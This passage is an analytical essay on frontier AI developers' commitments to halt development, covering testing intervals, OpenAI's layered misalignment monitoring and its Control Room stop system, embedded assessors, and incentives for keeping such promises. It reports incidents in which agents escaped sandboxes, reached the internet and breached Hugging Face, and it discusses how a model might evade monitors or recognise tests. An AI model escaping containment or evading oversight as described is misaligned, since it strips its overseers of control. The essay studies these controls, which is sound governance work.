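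Amazon's policy also sets a threshold for automated AI research, alongside those for weapons and cyberattacks. If a model crosses any of these thresholds, "the development team will apply appropriate safeguards". The policy has no condition for halting development, which is a bigger gap for automated research than for the two misuse risks.

xAI separates the risks explicitly, into malicious use and loss of control, and relies more than most developers on numerical benchmarks. These make it easier to tell whether a model has crossed a threshold. But xAI describes its thresholds and procedures as ones it "may" use. Naver, a South Korean technology company, also names both loss of control and misuse. Neither policy has a condition for halting development.

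The framework of G42, a company based in Abu Dhabi, is closer to Meta's old one. Its thresholds cover only biological threats and cyberattacks, but it includes a condition for halting development. Magic, which develops AI for programming, also has such a condition, and its thresholds cover autonomous replication and automated research as well.

In METR's survey, developers that worried about autonomy, automated research or loss of control did not have a condition for halting development more often than the others. They would be expected to if developers followed the argument about where each danger arises. In December 2025, eight of the twelve policies named at least one of these dangers, and five of those eight had such a condition, as did three of the four that named none. Twelve policies are too few to say much about the difference between these shares, but naming a danger that arises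 inside the company did not guarantee a promise to halt.

### The developers compared

Google makes the distinction most explicitly, because its required safeguards for internal use depend on the kind of risk. OpenAI makes it at its High capability threshold but not at Critical. Anthropic and Meta explain where the dangers arise but mostly leave the choice of response to judgement, as do Microsoft and NVIDIA. The other six don't make the distinction in their commitments to halt, although xAI and Naver name the two kinds of risk separately.

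| Developer and date of policy | Dangers named beyond misuse | What could halt development | How it draws the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | Automated research, misalignment | Inadequate security | Explicitly, in its safeguards for internal use |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Automated research | A Critical capability, until OpenAI has specified safeguards | Explicitly at High, where only cyber ability requires safeguards against misalignment; not at Critical |
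| Anthropic, May 2026 | Automated research, sabotage | Promises that depend on competitors | Explicit about the source of harm, but leaves the response to judgement |
| Meta, April 2026 | Loss of control, including through automated research | Critical risk, until safeguards reduce it | Explicit about the source of harm, but leaves the response to judgement |
| Microsoft, as of December 2025 | Advanced autonomy, including automated research | Has a condition | Leaves it to judgement |
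| NVIDIA, as of December 2025 | Large-scale discrimination; considers a model's autonomy | Can pause when necessary | Leaves it to judgement |
| xAI, as of December 2025 | Loss of control | No condition | Separates the risks, but halts only deployment |
| Naver, as of December 2025 | Loss of control | No condition | Separates the risks, but halts only deployment |
| Amazon, as of December 2025 | Automated research | No condition | Does not draw it |
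| Magic, as of December 2025 | Automated research, autonomous replication | Has a condition | Does not draw it |
| G42, as of December 2025 | None | Has a condition | Does not draw it |
| Cohere, as of December 2025 | Harmful outputs, such as insecure code | No condition | Does not draw it |

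## What a halt has to stop, and when testing would trigger it

A company that promises to halt development has to decide which activities to stop and find out in time that it should stop them. Most frameworks leave both partly unspecified. "Development" could include pretraining, reinforcement learning, tests with tools, ordinary internal use and the use of models for AI research. Stopping only one of these leaves some of the risk in place, and testing just before release is too late to prevent most of the risk from these activities.

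### What each stop would achieve

The ordinary definitions of development and deployment don't help much in deciding what a halt should stop. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) defines development as designing, training and fine-tuning a system and applying safeguards to it, and deployment as releasing it to certain users or applying it to certain real-world tasks. Under these definitions, a halt to development would do nearly the opposite of what it should, because it would prevent a company from adding safeguards to a dangerous model but let employees keep using the model for work.

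It is more useful to ask whether an activity involves inference (running a model to produce output). The model takes no actions in pretraining, but the other four activities all involve inference, often with tools, and a misaligned model can do damage during inference.

| Activity | What stopping it prevents | What can continue |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | A more capable base model, with new abilities to misuse and new weights to steal | All use of existing models and checkpoints |
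| Reinforcement learning | New skill at acting with tools, and harm the model causes during training | Tests and internal use of existing checkpoints |
| Evaluation with tools | Harm the model causes during tests, often with reduced safeguards | Training and internal use, with less information about the model |
| Ordinary internal use | Misuse by employees, and harm through the systems they connect to the model | Training and tests |
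| Use for AI research | Faster development of later models, and sabotage of their training | Research by people or with older models |

Existing copies of a model stay in use after its training run ends, so the company would also have to find every job that uses a dangerous checkpoint or a newer model trained from it.

If a halt stopped all tests, the company would have no way to learn whether its repairs had worked. A halt therefore needs an exception for tests run in better isolation.

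A halt could stop all use of a model with tools. OpenAI already uses this boundary for monitoring, which it has required since August 2026 whenever anyone at the company runs Astra with tools, whatever the purpose. Nobody would have to decide whether a task counted as development, and the halt would cover most of the ways a misaligned model could act. It would not stop pretraining, and researchers could still ask the model for ideas.

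### Testing at intervals

Just before release is a natural time to test a model, because the model is finished and the company can withhold access until it has the results. During training, the model keeps changing, so the company has to decide in advance when to test it and allow for capabilities the model might gain between tests.

Early frameworks tied these tests to effective compute. According to *OpenAI Preparedness Framework*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, OpenAI's 2023 framework called for testing dangerous capabilities at least every time effective compute doubled. Testers would first train a version of the model to bring out those capabilities. Anthropic chose a fourfold increase as its trigger for testing, and Google DeepMind aimed in its 2024 framework to test at every sixfold increase.

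OpenAI and Anthropic have since moved towards other triggers. OpenAI now promises to assess a checkpoint if its forecasts suggest a severe risk before release, while Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Neither arrangement guarantees a test at a particular point in a training run.

An example shows how much could change between tests. Suppose effective compute grows 15-fold a year, because computing power for training grows fivefold and algorithms become three times as efficient. Suppose also that the length of task models can complete, measured by how long a skilled person would need, doubles every four months. The time between tests is then:

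Months between tests = 12 × ln(increase in effective compute) ÷ ln(15)

| Increase in effective compute between tests | Time between tests | Growth in task length | New task length, starting from four hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 3.1 months | 1.7 times | 7 hours |
| 4 times | 6.1 months | 2.9 times | 12 hours |
| 6 times | 7.9 months | 4.0 times | 16 hours |

With the sixfold interval, models could go from half a day's work to two days' work before the next test. These growth rates are illustrative, and the result depends on them. If effective compute grew ninefold a year instead, and task length still doubled every four months, the fourfold interval would last 7.6 months and task length would grow 3.7 times between tests. Slower growth in compute makes such a rule less protective if models keep improving for other reasons, such as better tools. A company could avoid this by also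 setting a maximum number of months between tests.

A more basic limitation of the example is that the trend in task length compares successive models, so it cannot show how quickly one model improves within a training run. Effective compute also accumulates differently within a run than between models. Suppose a company trains a model for 100 days at a constant rate, using four times as much effective compute as for its predecessor. The new model would match the predecessor's total on day 25 and double it on day 50. A doubling rule would therefore require tests on days 50 and 100. A fourfold rule would require a test only on day 100, and a sixfold rule would require none.

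Tests also take time. If the company kept training while it spent two weeks testing the day-50 checkpoint, the model would have 2.6 times its predecessor's effective compute when the results arrived. The company would therefore have to pause during the tests or choose a threshold well below the dangerous level.

A checkpoint from the middle of pretraining may seem less capable than it is because it has not yet learned to follow instructions or use tools. Extra training before the test can partly correct this. However, a short reinforcement learning run might make a model considerably more capable without using enough compute to require a new test.

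A safety margin like the sixfold one in Anthropic's original policy works only if abilities grow fairly smoothly. *A brief assessment of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* cites research in which in-context learning, the ability to learn from examples in a prompt, fully emerged over a fivefold increase in compute. It argues that the risk from a model could change over a threefold increase or less, which would make OpenAI's doubling rule wiser than Anthropic's fourfold one. The evidence is only suggestive, because in-context learning is not itself dangerous and a change over a fivefold increase does not show that one can happen over a threefold increase. But testing more often is worth the modest extra effort because it protects against a sudden change.

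Testers may also miss abilities that a model already has. In *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, thezvi argues that no testing team can find everything that people on the internet will discover after release, so companies need to allow for this when they set thresholds. The same caution applies to a halt, because employees or anyone who steals the model may also discover what the testers missed.

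Even a clear warning may not stop training immediately. *All the lab's AI safety plans*, a 2025 comparison on the LessWrong forum, quotes Google as saying that its governance bodies would review and approve a response plan when a model reached an alert threshold. If training continues during that review, a slow decision can use up much of the safety margin.

### Monitoring every run

In 2026, OpenAI greatly expanded its monitoring of models for signs that they are doing something wrong. Unlike periodic tests of what a model can do, monitoring gives information throughout a run, but only about behaviour that the monitors can recognise.

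OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes several layers of automated checks before a person responds. Probes look for worrying patterns in the model's internal activity. A second model then reads the agent's recent reasoning and actions. If it flags a concern, an investigating agent examines the whole history and can run code in isolation. For sensitive work, another system compares the transcript with network logs and other records.

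Running the least compute-intensive checks first reduces the compute needed for monitoring. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the inference compute being monitored, though this varies widely between workloads. If agents in a training run needed 1,000 chips to produce their output, the monitors would need about 200 more, which is substantial but much less than the capacity lost by leaving all 1,000 chips idle.

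The probes may miss new kinds of misbehaviour, so OpenAI also sends the second model a random 5% of the activity they do not flag. A single act of misconduct that the probes missed would have a 5% chance of reaching the second model. If the probes missed 60 such acts, and the samples were independent, the chance that at least one reached it would be about 95%. Random checks are therefore much better at catching repeated misconduct than a single disastrous act.

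OpenAI also tracks the number of warnings during training and uses these figures to decide whether to continue or modify a run. Tracking them could reveal that training is making a model less trustworthy, even if the model has not crossed any capability threshold.

OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring detects worrying activity. If the alert concerns a likely breach of an important security boundary, the responsible teams have another 30 minutes to establish conclusively that it is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. An agent could therefore keep acting for about an hour, plus however long the monitoring takes to detect the problem.

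The new rule to pause when in doubt is a significant improvement. Staff let the test continue after an alert on 27 June, before the Hugging Face breach. Under the new rule, they would have needed conclusive evidence that the alert was false before continuing.

However, too many false alarms could weaken the rule. If one job in 10,000 contained serious misconduct and the monitors wrongly flagged 0.5% of harmless jobs, staff would receive about 50 false alarms for every real case and might start to dismiss alerts too quickly.

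OpenAI tested its expanded monitoring on the recorded activity from the Hugging Face incident. Business Today reports that the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped from their sandbox, more than 30 hours before the breach. An hour to respond would have been enough in that case, but might not be if an agent could immediately publish a dangerous file or copy its weights elsewhere.

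The replay is encouraging but weak evidence about future incidents. OpenAI conducted it, and no independent validation has appeared. A recording also cannot show how agents would behave if they knew about the monitors and tried to avoid them.

### Stopping a run quickly

The September incident, in which an agent reached an outside chatbot, was a better test because the monitors were watching a live training run. They raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person started reviewing it three minutes later. OpenAI had expected the run to stop automatically, but it did not. NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* reports that staff were confused about whether it should have stopped, and somebody shut it down by hand about two and a half hours later.

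In November, OpenAI announced Control Room, which has a 35-second limit for carrying out an order to stop. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the system covers all inference in the company's research infrastructure. Diario TI's *OpenAI ya puede cortar en 35 segundos cualquier experimento con sus modelos* notes that the system addresses part of the same problem as the September failure, although OpenAI did not explicitly present it as a response.

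*Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes how Control Room stops research jobs. Control Room gives each job an identification number, which the job sends with every request for output from a model. The inference engine, the software that runs the model, checks whether Control Room still authorises the job. If a person or monitor has ordered the job to stop, the engine refuses the request. Stopping a job can take up to 35 seconds because engines temporarily store authorisations to handle the volume of requests.

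Researchers frequently change the code for their own experiments, so OpenAI put this check in the inference engines, where a faulty experiment cannot bypass the order. If Control Room fails, the engines reject all requests. The Insider, a Russian news outlet, reports that this protection already applied to research on frontier models at the time of the announcement and that OpenAI planned to extend it to other research within days. The company also searches for models running outside the system.

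Control Room stops the model's output, but CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out that the research process may keep running without new output. A program that an agent started earlier might also continue, so the company still needs to isolate or shut down the machines running it. Pretraining needs a separate stop because it does not depend on requests for output.

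The 35 seconds also start only after someone or something orders the stop. In September, Control Room could have ended the run within about 20 minutes of the agent's first contact with the chatbot if the reviewer had ordered a stop immediately, but it could not have resolved the confusion about whether to order one. CIOL notes that OpenAI has not published independent tests of Control Room, or figures on how often it has stopped a job or how often alerts were false.

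### Safety cases before a run begins

Monitoring and fast stops deal with problems after a run has started. OpenAI also wants developers to justify frontier reinforcement learning runs with safety cases before they start. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases in terms of deployment in a given context. Applying them to training is harder because the system changes during the run, so a safety case that is sound for the first checkpoint may be wrong for the last.

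A training safety case therefore has to cover how capable the model might become and what would make the company stop. If a company argues that a model cannot escape its sandbox, it would need to test later checkpoints against that sandbox and pause training if one escaped. Otherwise, the original argument would provide little evidence about the final model.

OpenAI's guidelines, published on 29 September, combine containment, monitoring and training against misbehaviour. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the recommendations include removing tasks that reward cheating, using checkpoints to search for weaknesses in the sandboxes, and keeping records that agents cannot alter. Developers should also measure how often models recognise that they are being tested, and set levels at which that rate would block further progress.

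The recommendation about test awareness could give a company a reason to halt that does not depend on a dangerous capability. If a model usually recognises tests, its good behaviour in them is much weaker evidence for a safety case. The company might then have to stop because it no longer has enough evidence that the model is safe, even if nothing has gone wrong.

The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not pretraining or deployment. OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it would be difficult to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. By November, according to Raj, the company required an approved safety case for every research job in which a model acts as an agent, which extends the requirement to many tests as well as training. The requirement's value depends on who approves the cases and how often they refuse. OpenAI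 says only that its Safety Advisory Group may review decisions about whether the protections are sufficient, with oversight from a board committee.

### Whether a fast stop can replace a halt

A company with good monitors might argue that it no longer needs to promise a halt at a capability threshold. It could keep training, stop any run in which the model misbehaved and correct the problem. Stopping one run would be far less expensive than stopping all work on a model, so staff might be more willing to do it. Monitoring could also catch behaviour that nobody had anticipated when writing the thresholds.

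The argument is fairly strong for misbehaviour that monitors can see and the company can reverse. If an agent contacts a website without permission, stopping its job may be enough while staff close the gap. Halting all training because the model reached a certain score on a cybersecurity test might do safety research more harm than good.

It fails for risks that do not involve misbehaviour. A thief who has copied the weights can run the model without Control Room. If agents speed up AI research as their employers asked, the monitors may find nothing to report, even if the next generation arrives very quickly. A threshold for security or the pace of progress would still be necessary.

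A fast stop is also unreliable against a model that can hide what it is doing, because a lack of alerts might mean either that the model is behaving well or that it has learned to evade the monitors. Testing how well the monitors detect misconduct can help distinguish the two. If the tests show that monitoring no longer works, the company should halt training that gives the model access to tools, without waiting for an alert.

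Copies of a model share weaknesses, so stopping one job may leave hundreds of others that could fail in the same way. A company could have a rule that a severe alert, or several similar ones, stops every job that uses the model. Control Room should make such a rule easier to enforce across OpenAI's research systems, because they all have to request permission for output.

Even if a job is stopped quickly, an engineer could restart it a minute later with a small change to its sandbox. A halt at a threshold can require the company to meet a specific condition before training resumes, such as showing that the model can't escape from the new sandbox.

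## Why a promise to restrict release is easier to believe than a promise to halt

A promise to restrict release is usually easier to believe than a promise to halt development. It costs the company less to keep, outsiders can see whether the company has kept it, and the company can reverse the decision later without having lost research time. A rule for halting development protects people only if the company follows it even when stopping is expensive and few outsiders would know whether it had stopped.

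### Cost

When a company withholds a finished model, it delays the revenue from that model, but its staff can still use it, and the computers that would have served customers can run experiments instead. If the company halts both training and research use, it keeps paying for idle computers, its researchers cannot do much of their work, and its future models are delayed while competitors gain on it.

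Developers say that caution can put them at a disadvantage against competitors. OpenAI wrote in *People must remain in control of the future*, a post of 30 November 2026, that its pause in September had put it at a competitive disadvantage and that it did not know whether other developers followed comparable standards. Anthropic warned investors before it listed its shares that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors", according to *Same Song, New Ticker*, a Tech Trenches blog post critical of the company.

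A developer gives up much less in a narrow halt. When Anthropic postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, other research continued. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the delay "very substantial", since leading US developers are rarely more than a few months apart, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). But Lifland, of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, estimates in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026) that such a delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks his model slightly underestimates the effect.

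A narrow halt that lets research continue may delay the next model by six weeks, but if researchers spend those weeks improving algorithms, the company recovers most of the lost progress. A promise of a narrow halt is easier to believe than a promise to stop all research, partly because it does less to slow AI down. It can still give the company time to protect the new model's weights.

### Visibility

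Outsiders can tell when a model has been released because they can use it. They can also test it to judge whether it has crossed a threshold that should have prevented its release.

Training runs happen in private, so outsiders may be able to tell that a data centre is busy, but not whether its computers are training a new model or answering customers. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date for its pretraining run or will see the day it starts. OpenAI's September pause was also hard to follow. TechCrunch asked OpenAI around the end of November whether the pause was still in force, according to InfoCom, a Greek technology news site.

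Even someone who knew about a training run might not know that it broke a promise to halt. They would also have to know that the model had crossed the threshold and that no exception applied, and the company has most of that evidence if the model is unreleased.

A company can make a halt somewhat easier to believe by describing it where lying is risky. Anthropic disclosed its delay to investors in October, a month before Amodei wrote about it publicly. Tech Trenches distrusts the company but believes it did postpone something, because a false statement to investors carries legal risk.

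Releasing a model also requires a decision, which gives a company's directors a natural moment to object. OpenAI (2025) described its board's Safety and Security Committee as having the authority to delay a release until safety concerns were resolved. But a training run continues until somebody stops it, so the company may never consider whether a promise to halt applies.

### Reversal

A company can release a withheld model tomorrow, and the model will work as well as it does today. But if the company halts development for two months and then discovers that the danger was imaginary, it remains two months behind where it would have been. Because a mistaken halt sets a company back more than a mistaken restriction, the company will probably want stronger evidence before it halts, and early signs of misalignment rarely provide it.

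Withholding a model can also cause permanent commercial losses, because the model loses value as competitors release better ones. Tech Trenches quotes an October post in which Amodei wrote that Anthropic had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by holding Mythos back from February to June. But Anthropic's staff could use Mythos during that time, so the company kept more of its research advantage than it would have if it had halted development.

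### A simple condition

These differences fit into one condition. A company that considers only its own interests will keep a promise if:

Cost of keeping it < chance of being caught breaking it × penalty if caught

The following numbers are invented. The units could be billions of dollars of the company's value, and the penalty includes lost customers, departing staff and any legal consequences.

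| Promise | Cost of keeping it | Chance of being caught | Penalty | Expected penalty | Does it hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict release | 2 | 95% | 5 | 4.75 | Yes |
| Halt training | 6 | 20% | 5 | 1 | No |

The promise to halt is far from believable, and better visibility alone would not make it so. If outsiders were certain to discover a breach, the expected penalty would rise to 5, still less than the loss of 6 from halting. If the chance of being caught stayed at 20%, the penalty would have to exceed 30. A believable promise to halt therefore needs a smaller loss or a higher penalty, and probably better visibility as well.

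### What the condition omits

The largest omission is the developer's own wish to avoid a catastrophe. Suppose a company believes that a halt would reduce the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point, and it counts a catastrophe as a loss of 1,000. The halt is then worth 10 to the company, which is more than it would lose by halting, so it would stop even without a promise.

That wish may be sincere but still do little to reassure outsiders. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, considers a pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" but says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. Outsiders cannot observe what Anthropic believes. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei does not explain why he would recognise the danger in time. A company also has less reason to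 halt if it expects a competitor to cause the same disaster. If that possibility halved the benefit of a halt from 10 to 5, the company would continue.

The condition also overlooks that a company can withdraw its promise before having to keep or break it, as Anthropic did in February 2026. The company can then be criticized for changing its policy, but not for violating it. Even while the promise was in place, Williams and Freund thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause.

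Penalties also usually come months or years after the breach. If a company expects automated research to give it a decisive lead by then, it may not care much about the penalty. Promises to halt automated research could therefore become weaker as the research speeds up.

### When withholding a model is expensive, or convenient

Restricting release would cost some companies more than 2. It might cost 6 for a developer that earns most of its revenue from its newest model, or has borrowed heavily to build data centres. That developer's promise to restrict release would then fail too, even if it had a 95% chance of being caught breaking it.

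In the short term, such a company might even prefer to delay training, because withholding a finished product reduces this quarter's sales and delaying training does not. According to Tech Trenches, Anthropic released new versions of Fable and Mythos on 9 November while its next pretraining run was on hold. The delay will hurt Anthropic later if competitors have better models in 2027.

Investors' reactions are weak evidence of the size of these costs. The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026) reports that Anthropic's shares were trading 8.37% higher on the day Amodei announced the delay. But Tech Trenches notes that index funds had to buy the shares that day because a major index provider was adding them.

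A company can also have a selfish reason to withhold a model, since it keeps both the model and the freed computing power for its own research. If these advantages outweigh the lost revenue, the company would withhold the model even without a promise. Outsiders would see it keep its promise without learning whether it would accept a real sacrifice. A good record on restricting release is therefore weak evidence that a company would halt development.

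### Assessors inside OpenAI

Outside assessors who work inside a company could raise the chance that someone discovers a broken promise. Anthropic committed to such assessors in September 2026, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match it by giving independent evaluators "employee-like access". OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors.

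Each organisation has a useful but specific task. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six Apollo staff will spend four months investigating whether models try to subvert their own alignment or the controls on them, in training, tests and internal use. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. Transluce will examine the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests. Goodfire will study the inner workings of models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers.

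The assessors have considerable access by past standards. METR can sample the run's checkpoints, read its monitoring records and set its own priorities within the scope OpenAI has agreed to, which is narrower than METR had proposed. Apollo will publish two reports. Under terms quoted by Thezvi, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information but may not request a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how any removals affect its conclusions.

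Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* is unusually open about the pilot's limits. Transluce's staff will have six weeks, starting in early December. OpenAI must approve each person and decides whether to grant requests for further access. Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although the Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board will receive the complete findings. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI and says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's.

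Critics consider these terms a retreat from Altman's pledge. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* quotes Sydney Von Arx, the founder of a safety research group, who objects that none of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two seem free to talk to employees. If an employee who lacks prior approval contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that the terms and the amount of access vary greatly between assessors.

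OpenAI replies that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. Some limits are also reasonable, because a company has to protect its trade secrets and an assessor with access to everything would be another target for thieves. But these reasons justify security checks and redactions better than they justify letting OpenAI control whom assessors talk to.

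Employees matter here because they may be the only people who know that a team has quietly resumed work. Three safety researchers who had worked closely with METR on the Hugging Face investigation recently lost their jobs at OpenAI, ostensibly for sharing information inappropriately with outside collaborators. thezvi argues that other employees may now be less willing to speak, whether or not OpenAI was right to dismiss the three. One of them, Tomek Korbak, called Altman's September promise "an awkward overpromise".

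A more serious gap for a promise to halt is that none of the four assessors is responsible for checking whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments, as thezvi points out. METR might notice if the run it is studying continued during a halt, but it would have no particular reason to notice another run. An assessor checking OpenAI's compliance would need a list of all training and research jobs. OpenAI's Control Room might supply much of that list, since every research job must identify itself to get output from a model, but pretraining would need separate records.

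Limits on what an assessor can publish also weaken the effect. Suppose an assessor would notice three-quarters of the breaches that outsiders would otherwise miss. If the assessor could publish everything, the company's chance of being caught would rise from 20% to 80%. If half of those findings had to stay inside the company, it would rise only to 50%, and the expected penalty would be 2.5. The board's committee would learn of the unpublished breaches and could act on them, but customers and regulators could not.

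The dispute also illustrates why visibility is not enough to make a company keep its promise. Because the terms were public, critics noticed the difference from Altman's pledge within a day. If they are right that OpenAI broke its word, it did so even though it was almost certain to be noticed, presumably because it preferred the criticism to full access.

### Shared thresholds

OpenAI's proposal of 30 November is mainly meant to let a company stop to improve its safeguards without falling behind competitors that ignore them. Every frontier developer would have to demonstrate the same safeguards before passing each capability threshold. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) traces the proposal to an essay of 22 November by OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki, who wanted developers to agree on how to measure progress and on the improvements in monitoring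 that each threshold would require.

A halt becomes less costly for a company only if its competitors halt too. Suppose it costs the company 6 if they continue and 3 if they all halt, and that assessors have raised the expected penalty for breaking the promise to 4. The company will halt only if it thinks there is more than a two-thirds chance that all the others will. With three competitors, each independently 85% likely to halt, the chance that all three do is only 61%, so even fairly trustworthy companies could fail to trust one another enough to halt.

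OpenAI leaves open who would enforce the limits and what role governments would play. In Mint's *People must remain in control of future*, Altman calls the proposal "a high-level idea" whose details will matter a lot. Perplexity, the suggested measure of progress, would not yet help much with enforcement because outsiders cannot verify OpenAI's figures.

The idea is also older than the current concern about competition. OpenAI's earlier essay *Planning for AGI and beyond* favoured public standards for when a developer should stop a training run, and suggested that the most advanced developers might at some point agree to limit how fast they increase computing power. No such standard exists, which suggests that agreeing in principle is easier than setting a standard. But OpenAI now has a stronger reason to want one, because it has experienced the disadvantages of pausing alone.

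### Rules on the pace of development

Amodei's proposals, published the same day, rely on legislation and would change all three terms. In the passages that Lifland quotes, Amodei argues that companies at the frontier should face five kinds of rule:

| Proposed rule | Effect on a promise to halt |
|---|---|
| Companies assess risks whenever they start training a new frontier model or using it internally, and disclose serious incidents | Raises the chance of being caught, because an undocumented run would itself be a violation |
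| Government agencies or licensed organisations test models, and the government can block release, training or internal use | Raises the chance of being caught and the penalty |
| Independent evaluators get roughly the access of an employee | Raises the chance of being caught |
| Companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve later ones, and an agency can extend the wait | Lowers the cost, because domestic competitors have to wait too |
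| The government can block models that cross capability thresholds without matching safeguards | Raises the penalty, and lowers the cost for companies that would have stopped anyway |

The waiting period is probably the easiest of these to verify, since it has start and end dates. An evaluator would still have to judge which research improves capabilities and which improves safety. Lifland estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days, applied to every improved model from January 2027, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. Anthropic's 14-day wait would delay it by about two weeks if the company maintained it throughout the period of rapid progress. Both estimates are very uncertain.

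Lifland prefers capping the computing power that companies use for AI research to setting thresholds that depend on safeguards. Inspectors could measure computing power more easily than they could judge whether a safeguard is good enough. But a cap would slow safe research along with dangerous research unless it had exceptions, and deciding on those would bring back some of the disputes over judgement.

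When a government can halt a model depends on how the law defines the danger. Tech Trenches describes a draft bill that Anthropic had been promoting in Congress before Amodei's essay. Under it, only the Commerce Department could ask a judge to halt a model, and only if the model posed an imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring over 50 people, or of causing damage above $1 billion. The department could hardly prove an imminent risk of that size from a model that was subtly sabotaging safety research. Amodei's later proposal lets the government act on any "unacceptable risk to the public", which covers such a model but gives officials far more discretion.

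Some critics distrust that discretion. Freedom Bunker quotes Brivael Le Pogam, the co-founder of an AI video company, who argues that the regulator would become the plan's single point of failure. Lifland agrees that decisions to block models would be contested but thinks the government should have the power to make them, because the alternative is trusting companies to weigh risks to the public against their own benefits. Amodei wants a defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions.

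Existing law provides some penalty. ITPro reports that California sued OpenAI in November, citing the Hugging Face breach as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". But such a lawsuit punishes mistakes that have become public, and gives a company less reason to keep a promise when breaking it has not yet harmed anyone. Amodei wants to keep this liability alongside new regulation, so that a careless company could not escape responsibility merely by complying with the rules.

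American rules would not stop US companies from losing ground to Chinese developers during a halt. Amodei proposes restricting China's access to chips, chipmaking equipment and data centres, which would give US companies more time. Freedom Bunker reports his estimate that their lead is rarely more than six to 12 months. That is more than enough for a 90-day wait, but Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, and so would probably require an agreement with China.

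To see how the remedies could combine, suppose in the earlier example that assessors who can publish freely raise the chance of being caught to 80%, shared thresholds halve the cost if competitors follow them, and a law triples the penalty.

| Remedy | Cost | Chance of being caught | Penalty | Expected penalty | Does the promise to halt hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assessors alone | 6 | 80% | 5 | 4 | No |
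| Shared thresholds alone | 3 | 20% | 5 | 1 | No |
| Larger penalty alone | 6 | 20% | 15 | 3 | No |
| Assessors and shared thresholds | 3 | 80% | 5 | 4 | Yes |
| Assessors and larger penalty | 6 | 80% | 15 | 12 | Yes |

With these numbers, no remedy works alone, and both combinations that work include assessors. Without assessors, shared thresholds would lower the cost to 3 and a larger penalty would raise the expected penalty to 3, but the expected penalty has to exceed the cost. Giving assessors better access is the most practical first step because companies can do it without waiting for a law or for their competitors.

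A larger penalty will take longer to put in place. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports that AI legislation has largely stalled in the United States. Democratic leaders have called for a bill, and their party takes control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, but the White House may resist.

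## What developers stopped in 2026 and what they kept running

Despite these incentives, OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped some training or testing several times in 2026. All the halts were partial, and most lasted no more than a few weeks. Nearly everything known about the halts comes from the two companies, which also decided when to resume.

### OpenAI in July and August

OpenAI's first stop of the summer failed to keep agents off the internet. They reached it again within a day of the company resuming its cyber tests on 7 July. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of OpenAI's restructuring, questions how quickly the company resumed after "partial remediation". It argues that OpenAI's nonprofit must answer for such decisions because state attorneys general obtained commitments from the company about them.

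After discovering the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI stopped much more. In its research clusters, it paused frontier models in all runs that could execute code or use tools with possible internet access. This was close to a halt on all tool use. OpenAI restored limited code execution "fairly quickly", then decided workload by workload what could resume. It did not mention stopping employees' ordinary use of models outside those clusters.

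OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It used the time to strengthen its research environments, test them against attacks and extend its monitoring. The Insider, citing The Guardian, reports that OpenAI would not say when the slowdown began or when work would return to normal pace. According to the Chinese business outlet Yicai, OpenAI's Sam Altman still expected to release a new model soon and said the pause would affect later ones.

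OpenAI held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run for longer. Meanwhile, it used smaller training runs and tests to study the model's behaviour and check its safeguards. It restarted the run on 28 August, after introducing new safety and security requirements. OpenAI has not said when the hold began, but it was in force by 18 August. If the July breach prompted the hold, it lasted between 10 and 40 days. On 1 September, OpenAI was still holding back some smaller experimental runs.

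Outsiders had little chance to check any of this. METR (2026) and Redwood Research studied the July attack using data that OpenAI shared, but their task was to explain the agents' behaviour, not to confirm what the company had stopped. Yicai reports that online commenters asked what evidence could show that the security work was complete. Some suspected that a "safety pause" could be an excuse for a training run that was going badly. Nothing suggests that this happened at OpenAI, but outsiders could not have distinguished such an excuse from a real safety pause.

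### OpenAI in September

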